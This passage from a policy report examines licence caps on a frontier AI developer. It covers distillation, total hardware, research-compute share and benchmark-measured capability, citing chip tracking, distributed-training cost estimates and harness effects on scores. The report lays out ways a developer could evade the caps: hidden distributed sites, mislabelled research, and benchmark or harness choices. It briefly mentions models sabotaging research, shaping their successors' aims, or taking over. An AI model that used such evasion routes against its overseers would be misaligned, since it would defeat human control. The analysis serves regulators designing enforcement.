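> (1) If the licensee trains a model on any model's output, the operations used to produce that output count towards the trained model's total, regardless of who ran them or why. (2) The total of the model that produced the output also counts if the licensee or an affiliate trained that model after this condition took effect. (3) If any other model's total exceeds the cap, by the regulator's estimate if necessary, the licensee may use no more than 10^23 operations in all on training that continues from that model's parameters or uses its output. The regulator may approve more for a stated repair. (4) Output that reaches the licensee only as part of general public text is exempt.

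The student in the example would use 230 times the allowance in paragraph 3, so the developer couldn't train it. The developer could still fine-tune the teacher or distil it into a very small model, for instance one with four billion parameters trained on about four trillion tokens. As the cap falls each quarter, models that complied when new will later exceed it, and paragraph 3 will then apply to them automatically.

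Under the clause, the developer would have to train any large new model without data from its best existing model or from any competitor's model above the cap. It would need either to pay people to write more of the data or to generate it with weaker models. It could still use a stronger model as an assistant, since the clause covers only output that goes into training. The US agencies say that MiniMax, one of the six Chinese companies, used Anthropic's Claude Code in this way to write and analyse its own software.

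## Capping cluster size and total hardware

The training limits described so far depend on records of what a developer ran. A regulator could cap the developer's hardware instead. AI chips are physical objects with serial numbers, only a few factories make them, and a developer must have them in place before a large run can start. If an inspector finds 20,000 chips over the cap, the developer is in breach, with no need to argue about which computation belongs to which model.

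The drawback of capping total hardware is that developers use the same chips to train models and to serve customers. A tight cap would hurt existing products, whereas a cap on training would not. The regulator would therefore probably set the cap close to the hardware the developer already has, as the Federal Reserve did when it capped Wells Fargo's assets at their existing level. A frontier developer could still do very large training runs with that much hardware.

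### Choosing a unit

| Unit | What it measures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Objects an inspector can count | Differences in speed |
| H100-equivalents | Speed relative to an Nvidia H100 | Memory, and connections between chips |
| Total processing performance | Speed multiplied by the length of the numbers | Memory, and connections between chips |
| Memory | The size of model the chips can hold | Speed |
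| Megawatts | The electricity a site can draw | How much computing each watt provides |

A cap on the number of chips is simple but easy to exploit. Ten thousand of Nvidia's older A100 chips have about as much computing power as 3,200 H100s, while 10,000 of the chips in its GB200 servers have about as much as 22,800. A developer could more than double its capacity without exceeding the cap by replacing its H100s with the GB200 chips. A cap in megawatts has a similar weakness, because newer chips do more computation with the same amount of power.

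Total processing performance (TPP), which US export rules use, multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by how many bits each number has. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824 at 16 bits and almost the same at 8 bits, because its speed doubles. But a chip designed mainly for 8-bit work might have a TPP of 16,000 at 16 bits and 32,000 at 8 bits. A licence should use the highest TPP for each chip and divide it by 15,824 to get H100-equivalents.

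Even then, two clusters of equal size may not train at equal speed. Fifty A100s and 16 H100s both come to about 16 H100-equivalents, but the H100s, unlike the A100s, can double their operations per second by switching to 8-bit floating-point numbers. Under a training cap that counts every operation equally, the H100s could reach the limit in half the time.

### MIRI's covered chip cluster

MIRI's draft treaty defines a "covered chip cluster" as any set of AI chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more than 1,280 GB of memory, the total for 16 H100s. Every such cluster would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection.

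Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100s to fit the draft's limits on training. With 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, that many would take about a week to reach the approval level of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the ceiling of 10^24. The 16 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. A lower number would give more protection but would be harder to enforce, because small clusters are hard to find.

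The memory limit covers slow chips with a lot of memory. Fifty 80 GB A100s have 4,000 GB in total, over three times as much as 16 H100s of similar combined speed, so they can train a larger model. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, criticised the draft for counting only speed and proposed the 1,280 GB limit, which the draft now includes.

The definition treats chips as one networked cluster if they meet any of three tests:

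- They are in the same place. Three eight-chip H100 servers in one building count together.
- The connections between separate machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total. This is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary users should not meet it by accident.
- They are networked to work on the same task, however slow the connection.

The third test is the hardest to apply, because an inspector has to know what the chips are doing. It is also the most important, since developers can now train a model across distant sites with slow connections.

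The draft also prohibits owners from splitting clusters or rotating chips between sites to avoid monitoring. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction. A register, updated at least every 90 days, lists the chips' location, type, quantity and connections, with serial numbers where available. Owners must give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A licence could adopt these rules with little change.

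MIRI chose the limit of 16 H100-equivalents for a worldwide halt, as the most hardware anyone could keep outside monitored facilities. A cap on one large developer would be far higher. The sample clause at the start uses 100,000, which is 6,250 times as many. President Biden's executive order required companies to report clusters of roughly that size, at 10^20 operations per second, if their internal connections were fast enough.

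A regulator capping a single developer should limit the developer's total hardware, wherever the chips are, because a limit on each cluster would let the developer build ten clusters and connect them. Rahman cites a study that found it technically feasible to train one model across 23 large data centres linked by 4,800 km of fibre-optic cable.

### How long a hardware cap delays a run

At 40% utilisation with 16-bit numbers, 10,000 H100-equivalents perform about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP a day, or about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days and 10^26 FLOP in about 290 days. The last column uses MIRI's assumptions of 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, which give a higher speed.

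| H100-equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Time at the faster rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 8 years | 3.2 years |
| 10,000 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 290 days | 117 days |
| 100,000 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 29 days | 12 days |

A hardware cap without a limit on duration therefore only delays a run. The delay might still stop the developer if it had a reason not to wait. Rahman uses a simple formula for the longest run worth starting:

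*longest run in years = 1 / (hardware growth + software growth + spending growth)*

At current growth rates, if a training run lasts longer than about four and a half months, a developer that starts later with better chips, better methods and more money will overtake it. The growth rates are continuous annual rates.

A capped developer can't benefit from waiting for more computing capacity, so only better methods give it a reason to delay a training run. If methods improve threefold a year, the formula gives a longest worthwhile run of about 11 months. In that time, a developer with 10,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10^26 FLOP, and one with 100,000 could reach about 10^27.

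A 90-day limit on each run would be as easy to evade as a compute limit on each run. To prevent that, the limit would have to count training days over the model's life, and it would be simpler to limit the model's total compute.

A hardware cap is more useful as a backstop to a cap on training compute, because it gives inspectors time. A developer with 10,000 H100-equivalents would probably need months to exceed a training cap of 10^26 FLOP, so a quarterly inspection could catch it. A developer with 100,000 could exceed the cap between two monthly inspections.

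### Splitting a run between hidden sites

A capped developer might try to keep extra chips at many small sites that it doesn't declare. In ordinary training, chips exchange data constantly over very fast connections. In distributed training, each site works on its own copy of the model for a while, then exchanges a compressed summary of its changes with the others. Rahman estimates how much this costs the developer in two steps:

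*local-equivalent compute = operations performed × efficiency*

*quality-adjusted compute = local-equivalent compute × model-size penalty*

The first step converts the work into the equivalent amount for a single cluster. Efficiency falls because the copies diverge between exchanges, compression loses information, and combining many copies works less well than training one. Combining copies usually causes the largest loss, leaving between 15% and 90% of the compute effective. Splitting one copy between several sites reduces efficiency further. The second step accounts for the limited memory at each site, which forces the developer to train a smaller model than is ideal, on more data.

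Rahman assumed that no site exceeded 16 H100-equivalents, that the sites used ordinary 100-megabit internet connections, and that training could last about two years. The table shows the cheapest arrangement found for each target. In these scenarios, Rahman applied the limit on speed but not the one on memory.

| Target (local-equivalent FLOP) | Sites | Hardware cost | Quality-adjusted FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
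| 10^24 | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

This is a serious problem for MIRI's treaty, which someone could break for less than $2 million. It is a much smaller problem for a cap of 10^26 FLOP. The developer would spend $3.8 billion on secret hardware to get a model about as good as one from an efficient run of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, and it could lawfully train a better model within the cap.

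The danger from hidden hardware grows as the cap falls. After three years of the reductions proposed earlier, the cap would be 3.7 × 10^24, and $31 million of hidden hardware would produce the equivalent of 1.7 times that. Larger hidden sites would also make the most ambitious runs considerably cheaper.

These figures are extrapolations. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, and the main efficiency estimates come from experiments with at most 16 copies of a model. Rahman also assumes more fresh training data than anyone has yet collected from the open web. However, the techniques are improving, and Rahman considers the quality adjustment too harsh where a model is only moderately smaller than ideal. The finding that hidden sites can exceed the thresholds is more reliable than the exact costs.

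Rahman recommends four countermeasures: a chip registry with location checks, rewards for whistleblowers, short-notice inspections, and compulsory registration of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, measured by either speed or memory. The memory rule would reduce the largest model that fits at an unregistered site from 240 billion parameters to about 91 billion. A developer using such sites would then need about five times as many for the same quality, and a 10^25 FLOP model would cost about 50% more. Restricting internet speeds or monitoring traffic would achieve little, because the sites need less bandwidth than an average American household has.

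More sites also mean more staff who might report the scheme. In May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward people who report illegal chip exports, according to Senator Warner's office (2026). An AI regulator could offer similar rewards for reports of undeclared hardware. The regulator could also use MIRI's figure of 16 as the registration threshold and set the cap thousands of times higher.

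*The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, describes how distributed training and the spread of chips make each other worse. Most of the world's AI computing capacity is in a few large data centres, but if the total keeps growing, even a small untracked share could be enough for a large training run. Once chips have spread widely, governments may be unable to recover them. A hardware cap also does little to contain a finished model, which may need only a few chips to run even if it took 10,000 or 100,000 to train.

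The paper recommends that governments track existing chips now and encourage small buyers to rent computing from large cloud companies instead of buying chips. This would keep the hardware where inspectors can find it, but rented capacity would become an even larger share of the computing capacity a licence must count.

### Owned, controlled or used

A cap on the chips a developer owns would be almost useless, because the developer could rent the rest. Capping the chips it uses would cover rentals but miss idle chips that it could switch on at any time. A better test is whether the developer controls what the chips run, but companies can write contracts that leave this unclear. The safest rule is to count every chip that the developer owns, uses or controls, and to count each one only once.

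The licence needs to limit peak hardware as well as the average, because rented capacity can change quickly. A developer that owns 80,000 H100-equivalents and rents another 60,000 for 30 days of a 90-day quarter averages 100,000 over the quarter. During those 30 days, however, it has 140,000 and could perform about 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

Cloud companies already record customers' chip use for billing, so they could report it to the regulator. But each company sees only its own customers, and none sees chips on the developer's premises, as Ansari points out. A customer can also divide its work among several cloud companies. The licence should therefore require the developer to name all the cloud companies it uses and let them send their records directly to the regulator, which can add them up.

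Current law does not cover some chip rentals. Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in overseas data centres instead of buying them, and the proposed Remote Access Security Act would let the US Commerce Department regulate this, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. A licence can cover a domestic developer's foreign rentals without a new export law by counting them towards the cap.

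When a developer shares a data centre through a **joint venture**, the regulator should count the most hardware that the developer is entitled to use at one time. If a developer owns 40% of a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents but its contract lets it use the whole site for a month, the regulator should count all 100,000. A count based on ownership would give only 40,000.

The cap has to cover the developer's **affiliates**, as a training cap does. But a developer such as Google DeepMind belongs to a group that also runs a search engine and a cloud business, and counting all the group's chips would cap businesses that had nothing to do with the breach. It is reasonable to exempt chips that the developer cannot use, provided that inspectors can check how those chips are used.

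A cloud company that sells access to the capped developer's finished models needs similar treatment. Its chips could stay outside the cap while they only serve its customers, but they should count once they train a model for the developer or generate training data for such a model.

A clause might read:

> (1) The licensee's AI hardware must not exceed 100,000 H100-equivalents on average over any quarter, or 110,000 at any time. (2) This total includes every AI chip, in use or not, that the licensee, its affiliates or anyone acting for them owns, controls or has a right to use. (3) The total excludes chips kept for other business if the regulator has confirmed that they are not used for training, research or data generation for the licensee. (4) The licensee must register every site where it has more than 16 H100-equivalents or 1,280 GB of chip memory.

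### Checking the number of chips

The regulator has to confirm the hardware the developer declares and find any it doesn't. To confirm declared hardware, inspectors can visit the data centre, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. Ansari rates inspection as ready to use, although it takes a lot of staff and doesn't provide continuous coverage.

Finding undeclared hardware is harder. Scher and colleagues use their own judgement, not measured detection rates, to rate how useful each method would be to a government looking for clusters within its own borders.

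| Method | 10,000 H100-equivalents or more | 1,000 | 100 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply-chain records | Very useful | Very useful | Some use | Some use |
| Inspections | Very useful | Very useful | Very useful | Some use |
| Satellite and aerial images | Very useful | Some use | – | – |
| Power data | Some use | – | – | – |
| Location checks through chip software | – | – | Some use | Some use |

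A developer could hide 10,000 extra chips more easily at ten sites than at one. For this reason, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips from the factory over searching for secret data centres.

Purchase records are a good starting point for a licensed company, because it has accounts to audit. At Rahman's prices, 10,000 H100s would cost about $250 million, or $500 million with servers and other equipment. Spending on that scale is difficult to hide from an auditor unless an unknown third party buys the chips.

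Sales records become less reliable after the first sale. In March 2026 prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Nvidia describes the known diversion as insignificant. This wide disagreement suggests that nobody has a good count of resold chips.

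**A chip registry** would track each chip from manufacture to destruction. Ansari considers one achievable in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories were making the most advanced chips in 2023. It would work best for new chips, since a developer could still mix registered chips with older ones that had never been registered.

**Location checks** rely on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server at a known place sends a chip a coded message and times the reply. If the reply takes two thousandths of a second, the chip can't be more than 300 km away. Using several servers narrows the area, but usually not to a single building. Under a cap, the checks would mainly be used to detect that a registered chip had moved or stopped responding.

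Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that the technique has worked in demonstrations on H100s. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The main weakness is that anyone who extracted the secret key identifying a chip could make that chip appear to be somewhere else.

The chip industry has given conflicting accounts of whether location checks are practical. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements in the proposed Chip Security Act "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but that Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet them. The Standard reports that Nvidia has since said it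 will require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking technology.

The bill would make chipmakers track advanced chips and report suspected diversion (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*, 2026). It would accept inspections or company declarations instead of signals from the chips, but declarations would give the regulator little assurance about a developer it already distrusts. Congress was still considering chip-tracking legislation on December 3, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

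Power data and satellite images can reveal large sites but can't give an accurate chip count. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts before cooling and other equipment. Supplying that much power takes large transmission lines and substations, which satellites can see. But the same power could run a different number of newer chips, or a supercomputer used for climate modelling. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring wrongly flags other computing as AI training. An unexplained power load is therefore a good reason to inspect a site, but it is weak evidence of a breach.

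Foster plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to confirm that it had a licence before going online. A regulator could then enforce a hardware cap by issuing only as many chip licences as the cap allowed. Ansari cites estimates of 18 months to four years to develop such controls, and another four years for enough of the new chips to enter use. Until then, the regulator would have to rely mainly on audits, registration and inspections.

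## Capping the share of compute used for research

A cap on research and development (R&D) compute limits how much compute a developer can use for experiments, training and other research. Unlike a hardware cap, it does not limit how many customers the developer can serve. It also covers work that a cap on training runs misses. Before training the model it will release, a developer runs experiments at various sizes, generates synthetic data and trains models it never releases.

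### How developers divide their compute

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' R&D compute spending with the estimated cost of the final training runs for their released models.

| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
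| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

If final training runs take a tenth of a developer's compute budget, halving all of them frees only 5% of the budget, which the developer can spend on more experiments. OpenAI probably used a smaller final run for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, but its yearly spending on R&D compute rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion, according to Epoch AI.

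The percentages are rough. They measure spending, and chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of operations than of spending. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on an uncertain estimate for one video model, and falls to about 12% without that model.

Epoch AI based its OpenAI figure on press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024. The documents listed $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for running models, and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion for research. On that assumption, R&D (training plus research) took about 74% of OpenAI's compute spending, excluding what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

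By 2025 compute was split roughly evenly between research and serving customers, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), although another Epoch AI analysis puts the customers' share at about 40%. OpenAI's accounts can't be used to check these estimates, because the figures TechSpot reports for 2025, $19.18 billion for R&D and $7.5 billion for the cost of revenue, aren't for compute alone.

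A regulator would therefore need the developer's own records. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, wants frontier developers to publish how they divide their compute, but advises against requiring this by law. A licence condition would legally require disclosure, though the developer could report to the regulator in confidence.

### Minimum shares for customers and safety

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposed in *How to pace the US frontier* that developers use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. At most 5% would remain for making models more capable, including all training for that purpose. If nearly all of OpenAI's R&D in 2025 was capability work, the cap would have cut that work from about half of the company's compute to 5%.

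The proposal would apply to every frontier developer, whether or not it has broken a rule. The minimum share of compute for safety work would start at 5%, low enough to do little harm if a developer secretly used it all for capability research. Once the publication rules worked, the government would raise the minimum to 25%. Developers could also meet it by donating compute to outside safety organisations.

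To model the effects, the AI Futures Project assumed that the limits would begin when AI could fully automate software engineering. It also assumed that the published safety research would improve capabilities as much as spending another 5% of compute directly on capabilities would. In the model, the limits gained time mostly at relatively low capability levels. The project considers this the wrong place to gain time, because it expects that AI will later be both more dangerous and more useful for safety research.

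Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, developed the idea into a direct cap on capability research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better successors. They think this would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to agree on something more durable. The estimate depends on a contested forecast of how fast AI will automate research. A cap on one developer would delay only that developer's work.

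The August proposals took less than a week to write, and the AI Futures Project calls them tentative. It warns that developers could stockpile training data before the limits begin, and that human researchers would keep finding cheaper ways to run models. It estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the whole US industry halted.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) compares taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capability research. In Gan's economic model, taking it from customers and doing more of the safety work early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower initial risk. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by at most one more percentage point. This is an argument against a 70% minimum for customers, which would leave less compute for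 safety. But the initial risks are assumptions, and taking compute from customers does not delay new capabilities. A regulator punishing a breach would usually also want to delay the developer's next model.

### Why a percentage is not enough

A percentage limit lets research compute grow with the company. Five per cent of a fleet of 1,000,000 H100-equivalents is 50,000. If the developer doubles its fleet, it can double its research compute to 100,000 without breaking the limit. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI has grown much faster than that.

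| End of year | OpenAI's fleet, in H100-equivalents | 5% of the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 | 5,200 |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 19,300 |
| 2025 | 1,743,000 | 87,200 |

Five per cent of OpenAI's 2025 fleet is equal to about 85% of all the compute the company had two years earlier. At 40% utilisation, that share could perform 10^26 operations in about 34 days. It could also run almost 11,000 experiments at once with eight chips each, and Barnett found that eight chips were enough for about half of past innovations.

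A percentage cap also gives the developer a reason to inflate the compute it uses to serve customers. Under a 5% cap, every 19 chips it adds for customers let it use one more for research, so it might offer free service to raise its research allowance. The licence therefore needs an absolute limit on research compute as well, with the lower of the two limits applying.

Research's share of compute depends on the unit used to measure it. Chips usually achieve lower utilisation when serving customers than when training. Suppose a developer splits its chips equally between customers and research, and they run at 10% utilisation for customers and 30% for research. Research then takes half of the chip time but 75% of the operations. Chip time is the better unit because the developer has to account for every hour of every chip. Converting it to H100-equivalent hours stops the developer from reserving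 its fastest chips for research.

### A hard limit or a tax

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a post by the blogger felipecalerof, makes the most detailed case for an absolute limit. It proposes a yearly cap on each company's total R&D compute, a tax that rises as the company approaches the cap, and a separate cap on individual training runs. The post would measure compute in operations across all research, including failed runs, because spending and chip time are easier to manipulate. That concern is reasonable for an absolute limit, but a regulator that uses chip time for the percentage cap may prefer to use the same unit for both.

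The argument for combining a cap with a tax is that they suit different harms. If danger rises suddenly at some level of capability, a cap gives the regulator more control over whether a developer reaches that level. If harm rises gradually, a tax discourages the least valuable research first and lets the developer continue with the rest. But the tax weakens as research becomes more profitable, because developers will pay more to do it.

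A hard limit is a better penalty for a single developer than a tax. Suppose a regulator taxed 25,000 H100-equivalents of research computing at 50%. At a typical rental price of $2 per chip-hour, a full year's use would cost $438 million and the tax would add $219 million. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, so it could easily pay the tax, which would have the same weakness as a fine.

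A developer under the hard limit can keep buying chips to serve customers, then move them to research as soon as the regulator lifts the limit. felipecalerof warns that progress could then be faster than if there had never been a limit. Lifting the limit gradually would reduce this risk. The post also suggests a higher allowance for developers that show they can manage faster progress safely, which would give a capped developer a reason to invest in safety.

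### Limiting the models that assist research

AI models now do much of the programming and some of the experimental work at frontier developers, so as the models improve, developers can do more research with the same small compute allowance. As an alternative to capping the share of compute, the AI Futures Project would let developers use a model for AI research only if its training had ended at least nine months earlier.

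According to the group's modelling, the nine-month rule would slow progress less than caps on compute share at low capability levels and more at high ones, which is closer to what the group wants. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage research or shape its successor to share its aims. Customers would probably use new models before the developer's researchers did, which would give outsiders time to discover faults. People who doubt that AI will speed up research very much have less reason to object, because they would expect the rule to slow progress very little.

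The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made a similar argument in June 2026, in a thread quoted by Willison (2026). Howard opposes slowing AI down, but said that if the company with the best model wants a slowdown, it should stop its own staff from using that model.

A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's post points out that capabilities could build up without feedback from real use, and that it is hard to say when training ends. A developer that updates a model every week could claim that training ended with the first version. A licence could restart the nine months after every change to the parameters, except for repairs that the regulator has approved. The licence should also cover models from other companies, or the developer could rent a competitor's newest one.

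To enforce the rule, an auditor would check which models the research staff and their automated tools had used, and read a sample of the work. The AI Futures Project would ideally exempt testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop the exemptions if developers abused them.

### Where research begins and ends

A share cap gives the developer a reason to label research as something else. The safest default is to count all computing as capability research unless the developer can show it belongs in another category. Dean and Larsen propose that each company keep a database of every job on its chips, recording the chip time, type of work, user, model and data. An auditor could then compare the labels with the jobs themselves.

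The boundary between safety and capability research is the hardest to draw, because many projects advance both. The AI Futures Project would avoid this problem by requiring developers to publish all results from research in the safety category, and all code except for approved exceptions such as code that reveals a model's design. A developer that did capability research in this category would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. The auditor would compare the publications with the full job records to check that the developer had not withheld any capability gains.

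A developer won't want to use its best models and code in work it must publish, so the safety research may become less relevant. This problem would be worse if the cap applied to only one company, because its competitors could use its results and publish nothing in return. An alternative from the same group keeps the research private. The auditor confirms that it is safety work and estimates how much the developer would gain by applying any capability findings to its own models. This protects useful work better but relies far more on the auditor's judgement.

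Serving customers can also be a way of collecting training data. A developer could train on its customers' conversations, or pay a customer to generate data with its model and return it. The AI Futures Project would have developers agree not to train on data from serving customers or buy AI-generated data from outside. A licence could instead count the compute used to produce such data as research. In an example from Dean and Larsen, capability research takes 64% of a company's compute, and serving customers whose data it later trains on takes 2%. Their summary gives a capability total of 66%, which suggests they would count both.

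The auditor would trace the sources of the training data and check that large customers were real, independent and paying a normal price. As a rough test, felipecalerof suggests subtracting the compute used for customers from the developer's total and comparing the result with its reported R&D compute. This would reveal research that the developer left out of its report, but not research that it labelled as serving customers.

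A developer could also pay another company to do the research. The five largest frontier developers probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so there is plenty of capacity elsewhere. felipecalerof would count toward the cap any computing or paid model access that the company controls and that benefits its research, and would treat related companies as one so that a developer can't avoid the cap by splitting into two companies.

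Counting only the compute that a developer controls would be too narrow, because a supplier could run the experiments independently and sell only the findings. The licence should also count compute used for research that the developer commissions, funds or has first rights to. An auditor would inspect contracts, investments and invoices, and could estimate the compute used from the price if the supplier had no records. At $2 per chip-hour, a $100 million contract spent entirely on compute would pay for about 5,700 H100s for a year.

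Even good auditing leaves some error, which limits how low the cap can usefully go. Dean and Larsen argue that a determined developer could get around basic checks, but that extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of total compute, a developer capped at 5% could use 11% for research without detection. A 15% cap would be easier to enforce, though the developer might still reach 21%.

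A clause might read:

> (1) In any quarter, the licensee's research computing must not exceed 15% of the computing it uses or 160 million H100-equivalent hours, whichever is lower. (2) Research computing means all computing by the licensee, its affiliates or anyone acting for them, except service to outside customers, safety research published under rules the regulator has approved, and other uses that the regulator has confirmed do not assist AI research. (3) Computing for customers counts as research to the extent that the licensee trains on data from it. (4) Computing for research that the licensee buys, commissions or funds counts as the licensee's own, and the regulator may estimate the amount if necessary.

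The absolute limit is about 15% of what 500,000 H100-equivalents provide in a 90-day quarter. At 40% utilisation, that would allow about 2.3 × 10^26 operations, more than twice the sample cap of 10^26 for a single model, so the licence would still need the training cap.

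## Capping measured capability

A cap on measured capability directly limits what a regulator fears, such as a model's ability to break into computer networks or help someone build a weapon. The developer could train as large a model as it liked, but could not use or release one that scored above a stated level on a named test. Better training methods would not loosen the limit, so the regulator would not need to lower it on a schedule. The limit would also cover a model that the developer had distilled from a competitor's or trained on undeclared chips, because the test measures what the model can do, regardless of how it was made.

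A cap on measured capability is hard to apply before training. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that we often learn what an AI system can do only after its developer has trained or even released it. This is why governments use compute as a proxy for capability. Before a run starts, a developer can only guess at the model's abilities, so it could spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model it is not allowed to use under the cap.

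A capability cap should prohibit using a model that exceeds the limit or training it further. Punishing the developer merely for having made such a model would be harsh and harder to defend in court. The regulator also has to test checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save at intervals during training.

### What to measure

The simplest limit is a maximum score on **a single benchmark**, for example "no model may score above 60% on this test". Anyone with access to the model can repeat the measurement. But a developer could leave out the training data that would raise that score while still improving the model at everything else.

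**A composite score** is harder to game than a single benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, using a method like that of Ho and colleagues. The AI Futures Project suggests an index of this kind, ideally with some private tests and a focus on risky abilities. If the index were a legal limit, a model could stay under it while being far ahead at hacking, because weaker results elsewhere would offset that strength. Epoch AI also estimates all models' scores together, so adding a benchmark can change the score of a model that hasn't changed. The licence would therefore have to freeze the list of tests and the formula.

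The AI Futures Project would mainly use such measurements to adjust its limits on compute. It also mentions barring models above a certain ECI score from AI research, but considers this more complicated than its nine-month rule. It thinks one country could hold that cutoff constant only if the cutoff were fairly high.

**A time horizon** expresses capability in hours of human work. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve:

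*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / horizon)^β)*

The horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, and *β* measures how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon measures task difficulty, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as the time a model can work alone. A licence that caps the horizon must also state the success rate. A model with a horizon of 12 hours and a *β* of 0.6 succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of about 1.2 hours. At that *β*, a 12-hour limit at 80% success would be about ten times as loose as a 12-hour limit at 50%.

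Time horizons are given in hours, which lawmakers may find easy to grasp, but they are measured on self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a January post on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports that horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter when it applied the method to visual computer use. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what models can do in real research. A regulator that took the hours literally would set its limit too low.

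The fitted curve can also lower a model's measured horizon when the model improves. METR (2026) recalculated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as if the model had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes. The horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because fewer failures on easy tasks made the curve steeper. Under a 10-hour cap, the developer could have complied by making its model more reliable on short tasks. Using the same slope *β* for every model removes this anomaly and also gave the best predictions in METR's comparison.

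**Tests of specific dangerous abilities** measure the potential for harm most directly. A clause might require that a model complete no more than two of twenty simulated attacks on a company network without help. For automated AI research, IFP lists three groups of skills to measure: engineering, devising and running experiments, and managing a research programme.

These tests cover only the dangers someone has thought of, and some of the abilities are hard to score. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). A limit on research judgement would depend on opinions like these, which a developer could easily dispute. A licence would work best if it limited several dangerous abilities that testers can score objectively, with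 a composite score as a backstop.

### Two harnesses on one day

A test result depends on the harness, meaning the software and settings the tester uses to run the model. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules. Models score higher if they need fewer moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two headline scores for the model on the same day in September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%. The table shows some of the settings that produced them.

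| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Standard harness treats every company's models alike, and Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long records. Under a 50% cap, Astra would comply in the Standard harness at low effort but exceed the cap at high effort. In the Provider Adapter harness, it would exceed the cap at every effort setting.

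OpenAI had already complained about this effect. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing its history raised the score of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games. A company selling a model wants the harness that gives the higher score, but a capped developer would argue for the one that gives the lower score, and could fairly point out that it is the test's neutral standard.

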